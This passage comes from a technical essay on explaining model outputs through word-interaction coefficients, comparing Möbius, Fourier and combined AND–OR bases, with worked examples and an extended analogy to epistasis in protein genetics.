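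Using both contexts avoids this problem. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2022) computes interactions between variables from log probabilities, first with all other variables at zero and then from a different background state. Together, the two sets of interactions identify all six two-input logic gates, which mutual information cannot do.

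For single words and triples, the sign of a Fourier coefficient also depends on the coding, so the −1 for the triple in 8·AND would be +1 under the opposite coding. The Banzhaf index removes this ambiguity.

### When is an interaction synergy or redundancy?

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of calling positive interactions synergy and negative ones redundancy. This makes sense for a pair in a fixed context, where a negative interaction means that the two words together add less than the sum of their separate effects. But it fails at order three. The three words in 8·OR are completely redundant, since any one of them produces the full 8, yet their triple has a Möbius coefficient of +8, the same as the triple in 8·AND. When all three words in 8·OR are present, the single terms add up to 24, the pairs subtract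 24, and the triple adds the 8 needed to reach the correct total, so its positive sign is not evidence of synergy.

Aghilar and colleagues use a three-input XOR to argue that one signed number per pair cannot separate the two. They replace masked inputs with random bits and measure the model's squared error. Every pair then scores zero under some indices and 1/4 in absolute value under others. But their setup changes the value function. The expected error is 1/2 if any input is masked and 0 if none is, so the reduction in error is an AND of the three inputs, even though the model computes a parity.

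They propose three scores for each input instead. Uniqueness is the smallest gain from adding the input in any context. Redundancy is the gain from adding it alone minus this smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from adding it alone. In their XOR example, each input scores 0 for uniqueness, 0 for redundancy and 1/2 for synergy. The next table gives these scores for the outputs of the three models here, using an ordinary fixed baseline.

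| Model | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8·AND | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 8·OR | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 8·XOR | −8 | 16 | 0 |

The scores clearly separate AND from OR. But XOR, which previously scored as pure synergy, now scores as redundancy with no synergy, because a word on its own now raises the output by 8, its largest gain in any context. Three scores are more informative than one, but they still depend on what replaces a masked input.

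*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls AND terms synergistic and OR terms redundant, and uses the sign only for the direction of the effect. In one of its examples, an OR of "fly" and "airspace" has an effect of −0.53 on the score for "rules" as the next word, so either word lowers that score. Labelling by type of term avoids the problem with the OR triple, but the labels depend on how the method splits the output between AND and OR terms. A two-word XOR equals an OR minus an AND, so the same pair can appear as both redundant and synergistic. *InstaSHAP* (2025) instead defines synergy and redundancy by the signs of two quantities from a functional ANOVA.

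### The double negative in "never fails"

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues read each Möbius term of the review "Her acting never fails to impress" as a condition. The intact review meets all the conditions, so the coefficients add up to its score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, and the remaining coefficients add up to −0.96.

This arithmetic is exact, but the negative coefficient for "never" gives the word's effect only when every other word is masked. In the actual review, "never" raises the score by 1.94. A reader can get this effect by adding up all the terms that contain "never", or directly from its flipped coefficient.

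On their conference poster for *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues print numbers for the same sentence next to the label "Fourier surrogate function":

| Words | Printed weight |
|---|---|
| never | −0.45 |
| fails | −0.61 |
| to | −0.01 |
| impress | +0.37 |
| never, fails | +0.70 |
| never, impress | −0.53 |
| never, fails, impress | +0.97 |

The poster does not name the basis of these weights. Masking "never" would lower the score by −0.45 + 0.70 − 0.53 + 0.97 = 0.69 if they are Möbius coefficients, but raise it by 0.70 if they are Fourier coefficients in the poster's sign convention. According to the poster, masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative, so only the Möbius reading gives the right direction. The list may omit small terms, which could explain why this calculated fall is smaller than 1.94. The label presumably refers to the fitted function, from which Möbius coefficients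 can be calculated.

PyPI shows a different top five for this sentence, listed here beside the poster's weights:

| Words | Shapley–Taylor score | Weight on the poster |
|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 2.173 | +0.70 |
| fails, impress | −1.615 | not listed |
| never, fails, impress | 1.592 | +0.97 |
| fails, to | −1.505 | not listed |
| impress | 1.436 | +0.37 |

The scores go up to order five, and Shapley–Taylor scores below the highest order are Möbius coefficients. The second and fourth entries do not appear on the poster, so two lists can disagree even in the same basis. The difference must come from the model, the output score or the estimation. The example code uses the probability of a positive verdict, so a pair's Möbius coefficient cannot exceed 2 and the baseline value cannot be negative. The printed results include 2.173 for a pair and a baseline of −0.63, so they cannot be the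 exact coefficients of the function in the code.

### The four words in the trolley prompt

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues also explain an error by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, on an altered version of the trolley problem, the moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who has not stretched. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. It chose "False" 92.1% of the time, although the correct answer is "True".

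According to Shapley-based scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the model's wrong answer. *SPEX* found a negative fourth-order interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original dilemma. Their figure highlights the words but doesn't give the interaction's value or identify it as a Fourier coefficient, a Banzhaf index or a Möbius coefficient. The appendix defines the value function as the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so a negative effect favours the wrong answer.

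The missing label affects the rank more than the sign. At order four, the Banzhaf index is 16 times the Fourier coefficient, so the two have the same sign. The Möbius coefficient equals the Banzhaf index if no larger set containing these words has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. But converting to Banzhaf only doubles the size of a single word's coefficient, so the four-way interaction becomes eight times as large relative to it.

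A negative fourth-order coefficient could also come from either an AND of the four words that lowers the score for "True" or an OR of the four words that raises it. The negative Shapley values for "trolley" favour the AND rule.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same interaction as a "dominant high-order synergy", whereas *SPEX* interprets negative interactions between image patches of a dog as redundancy. The two uses are compatible if synergy here means that the words jointly push the model towards "False". Subtracting the log-probabilities in the opposite order would make the interaction positive without changing the model.

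Butler and colleagues also tested the explanation by replacing words with synonyms:

| "trolley" | "pulling" and "lever" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | about 92% |
| replaced by a word such as "tram" | original | little change |
| replaced | replaced | near zero |
| original | replaced | no result given |

The third row shows that the four words matter as a group, which the scores for single words did not reveal. But the second row suggests that the error does not require all four, because changing "trolley" alone did not prevent it. If the errors also disappeared in the missing fourth row, "pulling" and "lever" might be enough to cause them without "trolley". If the errors remained, either group of words would be enough, which is an OR.

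The test could still be consistent with an AND. "Tram" may activate much of what "trolley" activates, whereas a mask token removes the word. The score for "True" may also have risen after the first replacement, but not enough to change the answer. Running all 16 combinations of original and replaced words, and recording the score as well as the answer, would show how the four words interact under synonym replacement.

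The explanation also does not apply to another model with the same weakness. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs, but its large interactions included "you haven't yet" and a negative pair of "A" and "trolley". Many words in the sentence about stretching had negative first-order values. When Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, even though the sentence contains a reason not to pull the lever.

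### Is a condition or an average easier to interpret?

Kang's group has argued for both bases. Slides for *Learning to Understand* by Kang and colleagues label the AND (Möbius) basis "easily interpretable" and the parity (Fourier) basis "hard to interpret". A year later, the group chose the Fourier basis for *SPEX* because noise spoils Möbius estimates. *Spectral methods* (2026) calls the Fourier coefficients very intuitive. In the statistics of experimental design, these coefficients are interaction effects, which measure how changing one variable alters the influence of others.

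An AND is easy to state as a rule, such as "add 8 if all three words are present". A parity is less natural as a rule, because few people would describe a review by whether it contains an even number of certain words. But a parity's coefficient has a simpler meaning once rescaled, because it is then an average interaction. A Fourier list is therefore easier to read as a table of average effects than as a set of rules that the model follows.

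Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a more principled case for the Möbius basis, based on what counts as a pure interaction. They argue that a method explaining the function $x_1x_2$ should report only an interaction between those two inputs. With a zero baseline, the Möbius basis does so, while the Fourier basis also assigns coefficients to each input alone. But purity alone cannot decide between the bases, because the result depends on how purity is defined. A Möbius term is zero whenever any of its parts is masked, and an AND is pure by that standard. If a pure term must instead average to zero over the two states of any of its parts, as every nonconstant Fourier term does, then a parity is pure.

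The choice is easier when the question is specific:

| Question | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Starting from a fully masked input, what does this group add beyond its smaller groups? | Möbius |
| Starting from the intact input, what does removing this group change beyond removing its smaller groups? | Flipped Möbius |
| How strongly do these parts interact on average over uniform masks? | Fourier, rescaled to the Banzhaf index |
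| How much of the variation over uniform masks belongs to each order? | Squared Fourier |

The first two questions are usually more relevant to a user who wants to know why a particular review received its score, while the last two are more useful to a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour under many different masks. Neither kind of coefficient predicts the effect of rewriting a word, which is a different change from masking it.

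### What can further tests establish?

Held-out masks test whether an explanation predicts outputs that the researcher did not use to fit it. Converting a complete fitted function from parities to ANDs leaves every prediction unchanged, so this test cannot show that one basis is right. Researchers can still use it to compare shortened lists, such as the ten largest terms in each basis. A researcher who publishes a top-ten list should report the accuracy of those ten terms, because the accuracy of the full fit is a poor guide to theirs.

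Replacement tests check whether an interpretation survives a change in the input that the masks did not cover. Even an interpretation that fits the masked outputs exactly can fail. Qin and colleagues closely reproduced model outputs for all masks using only the top 3–5% of interactions. But when a trivial change in the prompt's formatting altered the answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. The AND terms accurately described how the model responded to masking under one prompt, but most were not rules that it applied under both.

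Human annotations provide another check on which parts belong together. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important third-order interaction in *SPEX* consisted of exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This supports the choice of sentences, but it doesn't show whether the model needs all three or can answer from any one of them, because 8·AND and 8·OR also give their triples the same Fourier coefficient. A researcher would still have to remove the sentences separately and together to find out.

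## What have geneticists found when they compared the two bases?

Geneticists face the same choice of basis when they study combinations of mutations. They can make a protein with any subset of $n$ mutations and measure how well it works, so the mutations act as $n$ on/off switches. For small sets, laboratories have measured every combination, so both expansions can be computed from the same data. *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure* computes both for all 32 combinations of five mutations that affect resistance to streptomycin. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* does the same for all $2^{16}$ combinations of 16 mutations in a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that works as an enzyme.

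Let $m_i = 1$ mean that the protein carries mutation $i$. The mask of all zeros is then the wild type, the researcher's starting version, and $f(m)$ is the measured property, such as how tightly the protein binds another molecule. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

### One wild type or all backgrounds

Biochemists usually measure the effects and interactions of mutations relative to the wild type. Poelwijk and colleagues give a formula for these at every order, and it is the formula for Möbius coefficients. Averaging each effect over all combinations of the other mutations instead gives the Fourier coefficients, rescaled to the Banzhaf interaction index. Poelwijk and colleagues compare the first description to a Taylor expansion around one point and the second to a Fourier expansion of the whole landscape. They treat regression up to a chosen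 order as a third version of the same transform.

Their smallest example has three mutations that affect how a protein domain binds a short peptide. T-2F changes the peptide, while H372A and G330T change the domain. The values are binding energies in kcal/mol, and lower values mean tighter binding.

| Mutations | From the wild type | Averaged over backgrounds | Regression up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
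| none | −8.17 | −7.24 | −7.96 |
| G330T | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.17 |
| H372A | 2.05 | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| T-2F | 2.22 | −0.41 | 1.80 |
| G330T, H372A | −0.70 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| G330T, T-2F | −2.33 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| H372A, T-2F | −3.76 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
| all three | 1.67 | 1.67 | omitted |

T-2F weakens binding by 2.22 in the wild type but strengthens it by 1.54 in a domain that carries H372A, and its average effect over all four backgrounds is close to zero. The regression column uses the same 0/1 coding as the wild-type column, but its coefficients for single mutations differ from those in both the wild-type and averaged columns. Its pair coefficients equal those in the averaged column because pairs are the highest order in the fit.

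A second example, with four mutations in a potassium channel, shows that a large interaction may explain little of the variation. The last column below is calculated from the squared Fourier coefficients.

| Order | Mean size from the wild type | Mean size averaged over backgrounds | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.94 | 1.63 | 52% |
| 2 | 7.91 | 1.98 | 24% |
| 3 | 11.08 | 1.79 | 5% |
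| 4 | 19.07 | 19.07 | 19% |

Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four-way interaction dominates and that the lower orders are weak. The four-way interaction does have the largest Möbius coefficient, at 19.07, but its Fourier coefficient is only 19.07/16, or 1.19, and it accounts for 19% of the variance. The single mutation E395A, with an average effect of −3.52, accounts for 41%. Geneticists later disagreed over which measure to use, Möbius coefficient size or share of variance, to judge whether a protein is simple.

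### Twenty protein data sets

*The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 data sets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other proteins. Each data set covers between 3 and 16 sites. Twelve allow two states per site, and the rest allow up to 20, one for each amino acid. The number of possible genotypes, or combinations of states, ranges from 32 to 160,000. Some data sets have gaps, but each includes at least 40% of its possible genotypes.

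Their method, reference-free analysis, measures effects relative to the average phenotype of all genotypes instead of a wild type. The effect of a state is the average phenotype of all genotypes that contain it, minus the overall average. An interaction is the average phenotype of all genotypes that contain a combination of states, minus the overall average and all lower-order effects of those states. With two states per site, these terms are Fourier coefficients up to sign, and with more states the same definition gives an ANOVA decomposition.

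They also passed the sum of the terms through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a lower and an upper limit, because assays can't measure arbitrarily weak or strong function. They fitted the terms on part of each data set and predicted the rest. The table gives the median R² over the 20 data sets.

| Terms in the fit | With the sigmoid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Singles and pairs | 0.96 | 0.87 |
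| Singles, pairs and triples | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With pairs and the sigmoid, no data set scored below 0.92. Only 6 to 44 terms were enough for an R² of about 0.9 in every data set except one, whose sites the original experimenters had picked because they interact. Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, sampled from more than $10^{10}$ possible sequences and also found at least some proteins "remarkably simple".

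Reference-based analysis of the same 20 data sets gave very different results. Park and colleagues computed coefficients up to order one, two or three by subtraction from the wild type, then used them to predict the genotypes with more mutations. The median R² was below 0.2 at all three orders, even with the sigmoid. They conclude that using a wild type as the reference makes proteins look far more complicated than they are.

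The two models in this comparison differ in the data they use as well as in their basis. The reference-free model used genotypes from the whole landscape, while the reference-based model used only those with three mutations or fewer. With 16 two-state sites, that is 697 of the 65,536 genotypes. The reference-based model therefore had to predict the other 99% from 1% of the data, all of it close to the wild type, and the subtractions it relies on amplify measurement noise.

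### The reply and the answer to it

Dupic and colleagues, who produced some of the 20 data sets, wrote their reply to an earlier draft of the paper. They object that most of the original studies fitted 0/1 terms to all the genotypes by least squares rather than using subtraction. Such a fit gives the same predictions as a reference-free fit of the same order. Dupic and colleagues confirmed this on one of the disputed data sets, which records how tightly 65,536 variants of the antibody CR9114 bind an influenza protein. The two fits explained identical amounts of variance at every order.

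In their reply, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024), Park and colleagues agree that the predictions match and that each set of coefficients converts into the other, but they deny that the regression recovers effects measured from the wild type. The peptide example supports them, since regression estimates the effect of T-2F as 1.80, while its measured effect in the wild type is 2.22. Dupic and colleagues also acknowledge that such estimates are often biased.

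Both sides illustrate their case with an AND of two mutations, whose outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Dupic and colleagues use it to show that both codings describe the same landscape. Park and colleagues keep only the single-mutation effects and change the wild type:

| Genotype taken as the wild type | Effects of changing each site | Variance explained, according to Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
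| neither mutation | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| one mutation | 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| both mutations | −1 and −1 | 0.67 |

The last column matches the squared correlation between predictions and outputs. If R² is calculated from the squared errors instead, it is −0.33 in all three rows, because leaving out the pair makes exactly one prediction wrong by 1. The choice of wild type changes the coefficients, but in this example the change in accuracy comes from the scoring method. A regression on single mutations explains 0.67 of the variance whichever genotype is the reference.

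*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the two descriptions as members of one family, with one member for each probability distribution over sequences under which the sites vary independently. This family extends the expansions indexed by $p$ to sites with more than two states.

### What counts as simple?

Park and colleagues call a protein simple if low-order terms explain nearly all the variance. Dupic and colleagues reply that high-order interactions can be widespread and important without explaining much variance. In the antibody data, cross-validation selected a model with terms up to order five, and some fifth-order coefficients reached 0.5, which is about a threefold change in binding on the data's logarithmic scale.

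In their reply, Park and colleagues call this position self-contradictory, but it is algebraically consistent, as the ten-way AND showed earlier. Here, a fifth-order coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.00024 to the variance when five is the highest order in the fit, while a single mutation with an average effect of 0.5 adds 0.0625.

Noise could have produced the antibody's high-order terms. Park and colleagues simulated a protein with five sites and no fifth-order interactions, added a little noise, and fitted the complete model. The estimated fifth-order terms were larger than all the others. This problem with complete fits applies much less to a fifth-order fit over 16 sites, because each top coefficient is an average over 2,048 backgrounds.

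Dupic and colleagues estimate the error of these coefficients at about 0.005. Their formula appears not to account for noise in the 32 measurements that make up each fifth-order interaction. Including that noise raises the error to about 0.03, still far below 0.5, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the largest terms.

The two groups agree more about when to use each description. Park and colleagues accept reference-based analysis for a few mutations in one particular protein, if researchers compute the terms directly and treat the high-order terms with care. Dupic and colleagues recommend it for tracing how an antibody evolved from its ancestor, one mutation at a time. They recommend averaging over backgrounds for populations in which sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling them.

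### Interactions that depend on the scale

The sigmoid raised the median R² of single-state effects from 0.59 to 0.91, more than adding pairs did. In one antibody data set, 99.9% of the variants bound too weakly for the assay to detect. Single-state effects explained 1% of the variance there without the sigmoid and 97% with it. Park and colleagues infer that the mutations mostly add up on a hidden scale and that the assay cuts off the low values. Dupic and colleagues think such a pattern often means that binding requires several mutations at once, a high-order AND.

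Both accounts can describe the same measurements. For another target of this antibody, Park and colleagues find almost no specific interactions, but they also state that a variant needs all three of its most important states to bind measurably. The three states therefore act as a logical AND in the measured binding, even though their effects add on the hidden scale. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* likewise reports that two models fit one antibody landscape well, one with interactions up to order three and the other with a single overall nonlinearity.

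Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, argue that biochemists should stop interpreting such coefficients. They regard epistasis as the error left by an additive model, and compare high-order terms to the coefficients of a polynomial drawn through every data point. In their example, three mutations each change a protein's sensitivity and maximum activity, with no interactions in either, yet the measured output has pairwise and three-way epistasis. Their mechanistic model needs 10 parameters for four mutations, while a full expansion in either basis needs 16.

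The same thing happens when a researcher chooses between a logit and a probability as a model's output. Suppose the logit is −6 with two words masked and unmasking each word adds 4, so there is no interaction on this scale. The probability is 0.002 with neither word, 0.12 with either one and 0.88 with both, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of 0.64 and looks much like an AND. Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of a higher-order interaction, as *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* finds in data on yeast genetics and antibiotic resistance.

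### From mutations to masks

The algebra carries over to masked models without change, including the difference between computing ANDs by subtraction and fitting them by regression.

Outputs stuck at a limit are probably a problem for language models too. In the data set with 99.9% of variants below detection, ten single effects accounted for 90% of the variance, but Park and colleagues needed about 16,000 random genotypes to find them. For another antibody with equally many genotypes, almost all within the measurable range, 99 random genotypes were enough. If removing half the words from a prompt nearly always destroys the answer, uniform masks will produce similarly uninformative data, however simple the model's behaviour is.

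The argument for starting from a wild type does not apply to the fully masked input. A wild type is usually a working protein that exists outside the experiment, and evolution may have started from it. Nobody needs to explain what a model does with a prompt made entirely of mask tokens. The intact input is a closer counterpart to the wild type, and masking a word is a closer counterpart to a mutation. Geneticists' reference-based coefficients therefore correspond to *flipped* Möbius coefficients in a masked model.

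This also affects Dupic and colleagues' objection that averages can all change when a researcher adds another site to the study. Effects computed directly from the wild type do not change, because the new site stays in its wild-type state. In a masked model, allowing one more word to be masked does not change the existing flipped coefficients, but it can change the ordinary Möbius coefficients, because they now start from an input that also lacks that word.

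Both states of a protein site are real amino acids, so averaging over them combines two possible proteins, whereas averaging over masks mixes words with placeholders. Poelwijk and colleagues warn that most combinations of many mutations would not produce a working protein, and that averages over them would be uninformative about natural proteins. They suggest averaging over variants that still function. For a language model, the equivalent would be to average over inputs that remain meaningful text, which uniform masking does not guarantee.

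The median R² of 0.96 for singles and pairs was measured on up to 16 sites in proteins whose other sites stayed fixed, and it isn't evidence about language models either. Park and colleagues caution that larger libraries, with proteins that fold into different shapes, might reveal more high-order interactions.

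## Can the basis be chosen from data, or several bases combined?

A researcher can fit a model's recorded outputs in one basis and report the result in another, or look for the shortest description that combines functions from several bases. Either approach can give a better list of interactions than a single basis fixed in advance. But when the combined set has more functions than there are recorded outputs, the outputs don't determine a unique set of coefficients, so the result depends partly on the rule used to choose one.

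### Fitting parities and reporting ANDs

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues propose fitting a short list of parities, which avoids the noise problem of the Möbius basis, and then computing the ANDs from the fitted function. If $e(T)$ is the error in the Fourier coefficient of $T$, the conversion formula gives the Möbius coefficient of $S$ an error of

$$(-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} e(T).$$

Suppose a model computes an AND of five words with an effect of 1, and each output has an independent error with standard deviation 1. A researcher fits the 32 parities over these words to 10,000 uniform masks. Each Fourier coefficient then has an error of about 0.01. Converting to Möbius coefficients multiplies this error by $2^5$ for the full set. The factor is smaller for smaller sets, but their coefficients combine errors from several parities.

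| Order | Number of sets | True Möbius coefficient | Standard deviation of its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.08 |

Computing the five-word coefficient directly from 32 outputs would give an error of 5.7, about 18 times as large, and the ratio is the same at every order. The improvement comes from fitting few terms to many outputs. If the fit included the parities of all sets, conversion and subtraction would be the same calculation and give the same errors.

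A missing parity can do more harm than noise. Suppose that the outputs are exact, but the search misses the parity of all five words, whose coefficient has a size of only 1/32. The fitted function is then wrong by 1/32 on every mask, and its R² is still 0.97. Converting it gives these coefficients:

| Order | Correct coefficient | Coefficient after the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
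| 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0625 |

Thirty ANDs that the model does not contain have replaced the only one it does. Their sum is nearly right on every mask, so testing predictions on uniform masks would hardly detect the problem.

The *SPEX* search is also least reliable at high orders, where conversion magnifies errors most. It identifies a set from a pattern of signs, and Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder succeeds if the order of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee allows up to three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. The version they use also tries likely corrections. With their settings, the search takes 21,504 model runs for an input of 12 to 36 parts and about 43,000 for one of 1,000 to 2,000 parts. The conversion needs no further runs.

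Converting a list of Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients leaves predictions unchanged. The converted coefficients are also reasonably safe to report for single words and pairs if the list includes every important larger set that contains them. For an AND of order five, the error in each Fourier coefficient must be much smaller than 1/32 of the effect. If the list stops at a fixed order $\ell$, conversion gives the model's Faith-Banzhaf indices of order $\ell$ instead of its Möbius coefficients.

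### Splitting the output between ANDs and ORs

A second method keeps ANDs as building blocks and adds ORs, which are ANDs in the flipped coding up to a constant and a sign. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule with five inputs:

$$m_1m_2m_3 + m_2m_3 + m_3m_4 + \text{OR}(m_4, m_5).$$

It has four terms as written, but six if the OR is expanded into $m_4 + m_5 - m_4m_5$.

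For a trained model, nobody knows in advance which part of the output to explain with ORs. The method therefore introduces one adjustable number $\gamma(m)$ for each mask and sets

$$v_{\text{and}}(m) = \tfrac12 f(m) + \gamma(m), \qquad v_{\text{or}}(m) = \tfrac12 f(m) - \gamma(m).$$

It computes the AND coefficients from the first function and the OR coefficients from the second, then adjusts the numbers to minimise

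$$\sum_S |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + \sum_S |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

Li and Zhang used this objective in 2023, and it is standard in the group's later papers. To handle small noise, Lou and colleagues subtract an adjustable error from each output before splitting it. They limit each error to 1% of the difference between the intact and fully masked outputs, half the limit in the 2024 paper. The objective does not penalise errors within the limit, so the optimiser can use them to shorten the list even when the outputs are not noisy.

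The method needs the output for every mask. Lou and colleagues select ten words per prompt and leave the others in place, so each prompt takes 1,024 model runs and then 30 to 60 seconds of optimisation. Each additional word doubles the number of runs.

The resulting lists are short, usually 50 to 150 interactions per prompt in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that combined AND–OR lists were sparser than lists of ANDs alone for language and image models. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that any two functions that add up to $f$ reproduce all $2^n$ outputs when one is expanded into ANDs and the other into ORs. Close agreement with the model's outputs therefore does not show that the split is right. A close match after dropping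 the small terms shows only that those terms were unimportant for that split.

The existing proof of sparsity does not settle this question either. Chen and colleagues argue that Ren and colleagues' theorem about ANDs also makes a small number of ORs likely, because exchanging kept and masked words turns an OR into an AND. But the exchange also changes the theorem's conditions. The third would then require masking one word to have a substantial effect compared with masking several. A model fails this condition if masking either of two redundant words alone has little effect but masking both has a large one. The theorem also concerns the whole output, and neither part of a split output has to meet its conditions.

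### One function, several readings

With two parts, the AND and the OR are related by

$$m_1m_2 = m_1 + m_2 - \text{OR}(m_1,m_2).$$

The left side describes a combination that has an effect only when both parts are present, while the right side describes two separate effects and a correction for redundancy. Both give 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four masks. Minimising the total size of the coefficients selects the AND, whose total is 1 instead of 3, but for some other functions, several representations tie for the smallest total.

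The model with two maskable words has outputs of 2, −1, −3 and 6 for neither word, only "never", only "fails", and both. Adding any multiple of the identity to its Möbius expansion gives another exact description. The table shows four of them, all with a constant of 2:

| Description | never | fails | AND | OR | Total size without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDs only | −3 | −5 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
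| Mixed, first version | 0 | −2 | 9 | −3 | 14 |
| Mixed, second version | 2 | 0 | 7 | −5 | 14 |
| ORs only | 9 | 7 | 0 | −12 | 28 |

Both mixed versions reach the smallest possible total, 14, as does every weighted average of them. In one version, "fails" has a negative effect of its own and "never" has none, while in the other, "never" has a positive effect and "fails" has none. Counting terms doesn't help choose between the four descriptions, because each has three nonconstant terms.

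When AND and OR terms are combined, the outputs don't determine a unique set of coefficients, because $2^n$ outputs can determine at most $2^n$ coefficients. Two parts give four outputs but five building blocks (the constant, the two single parts, the AND and the OR). Ten parts give 1,024 outputs and 2,037 different building blocks. A single part is both an AND and an OR of itself, so the method can also divide its effect between the two types without changing the total.

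Chen and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They ran the method twice on the same BERT model and sentence with different starting values, and compared the 100 largest interactions of each type. For the smaller BERT model, 11% of the ANDs and 16% of the ORs appeared in both runs. For the larger one, the figures were 18% and 21%.

They attribute the disagreement to separate local minima with similar totals. But each coefficient is a linear function of the adjustable numbers, so the objective is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must therefore have either reached different solutions with the same minimum total, as in the table, or stopped before reaching the minimum. Linear programming could distinguish these cases and find the smallest and largest coefficient each interaction takes among all the best solutions. An interaction belongs to every best explanation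 under this rule if its range excludes zero, and is optional otherwise.

### Agreement between models

Chen and colleagues respond by explaining several models at once. For each set of words, their objective charges in full only for the largest coefficient among the models:

$$\sum_S \max_i |I^{(i)}(S)| + \alpha \sum_S \sum_i |I^{(i)}(S)|.$$

Here $i$ numbers the models, the sums cover both ANDs and ORs, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Once one model has a large interaction on a set, another can use the same set while adding little to the loss. The method also keeps the models' splits similar. In one example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions, compared with 16 when the researchers explained each model separately.

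When explanations are equally short, this approach can select the one that also fits the other model. But the objective rewards agreement, so the increase from 16 to 25 isn't independent evidence that the models use the same rules. A third model not used in the fitting would provide a better test.

Lou and colleagues avoid this circularity by fitting each language model separately. They used 20 prompts from each of two datasets and counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same set, type and sign. Depending on the model, each prompt had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. For pairs of the more advanced models, the shared interactions still accounted for 61–77% of the prediction score.

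That percentage compares net effects, so it hides interactions that cancel. Suppose the shared effects add up to 2, and the other effects are +10 and −9. The shared part then scores $2/(2+1)$, or 67%, although the other effects are much larger in magnitude. The researchers also chose target tokens that ranked highly in both models, which may favour agreement.

Interactions that two models don't share may not reflect a difference between the models, because two runs on the same model can yield different lists. A comparison between models should therefore include repeated runs on each model. The same control would help in the fine-tuning study, where Zhang and colleagues report that almost none of the interactions removed during training appear in a second model. An interaction can disappear from the list because the model changed or because the optimiser converged to a different split.

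### A different building block for each input

A researcher can mix building blocks and still have unique coefficients by choosing one form for each part: $m_i$, $1-m_i$ or $\chi_i$. This handles an AND multiplied by a parity, and it also handles their sum when they involve different parts. Take an AND over a set $A$ plus the parity of a separate set $B$, with ten parts in each:

| Building blocks | Terms |
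|---|---|
| Fourier | 1,025 |
| Möbius | 1,025 |
| Flipped Möbius | 2,047 |
| $m_i$ for parts in $A$, $\chi_i$ for parts in $B$ | 2 |

Changing the form of one part is easy. For each pair of sets that differ only in part $i$, a switch from $\chi_i$ to $m_i$ uses

$$c + d\chi_i = (c+d) - 2d\,m_i.$$

For ten parts there are 59,049 possible bases, few enough to try them all. For 20 there are about 3.5 billion, so a practical search would change one part at a time and keep the changes that shorten the list. Such a search can stop at a basis that no single change improves, even if a better one exists.

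Choosing the basis from data also makes the coefficients harder to describe. Up to a known factor, each coefficient measures an interaction with some of the other parts masked, some kept and the rest averaged over both states. If the search chooses a new basis for every prompt, the coefficient for the same pair of words can measure their interaction under different conditions each time.

### A dictionary of ANDs, ORs and parities

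When an AND and a parity share parts, choosing one form per part is no longer enough. A joint dictionary of all ANDs, ORs and parities still needs only two terms to represent the sum of that AND and parity. For ten parts, it has 3,060 different functions for 1,024 outputs, so it leaves even more freedom in choosing the coefficients than a dictionary of only ANDs and ORs.

The rule for choosing a short list then depends on how the researcher scales the functions. A list can describe an AND of two parts as one AND, or as a constant and three parities with coefficients of size ¼. Three common rules compare the two descriptions as follows, without charging for the constant:

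| Rule | Cost as one AND | Cost as parities | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 1 | 3 | AND |
| Total size, with parities of +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.75 | Parities |
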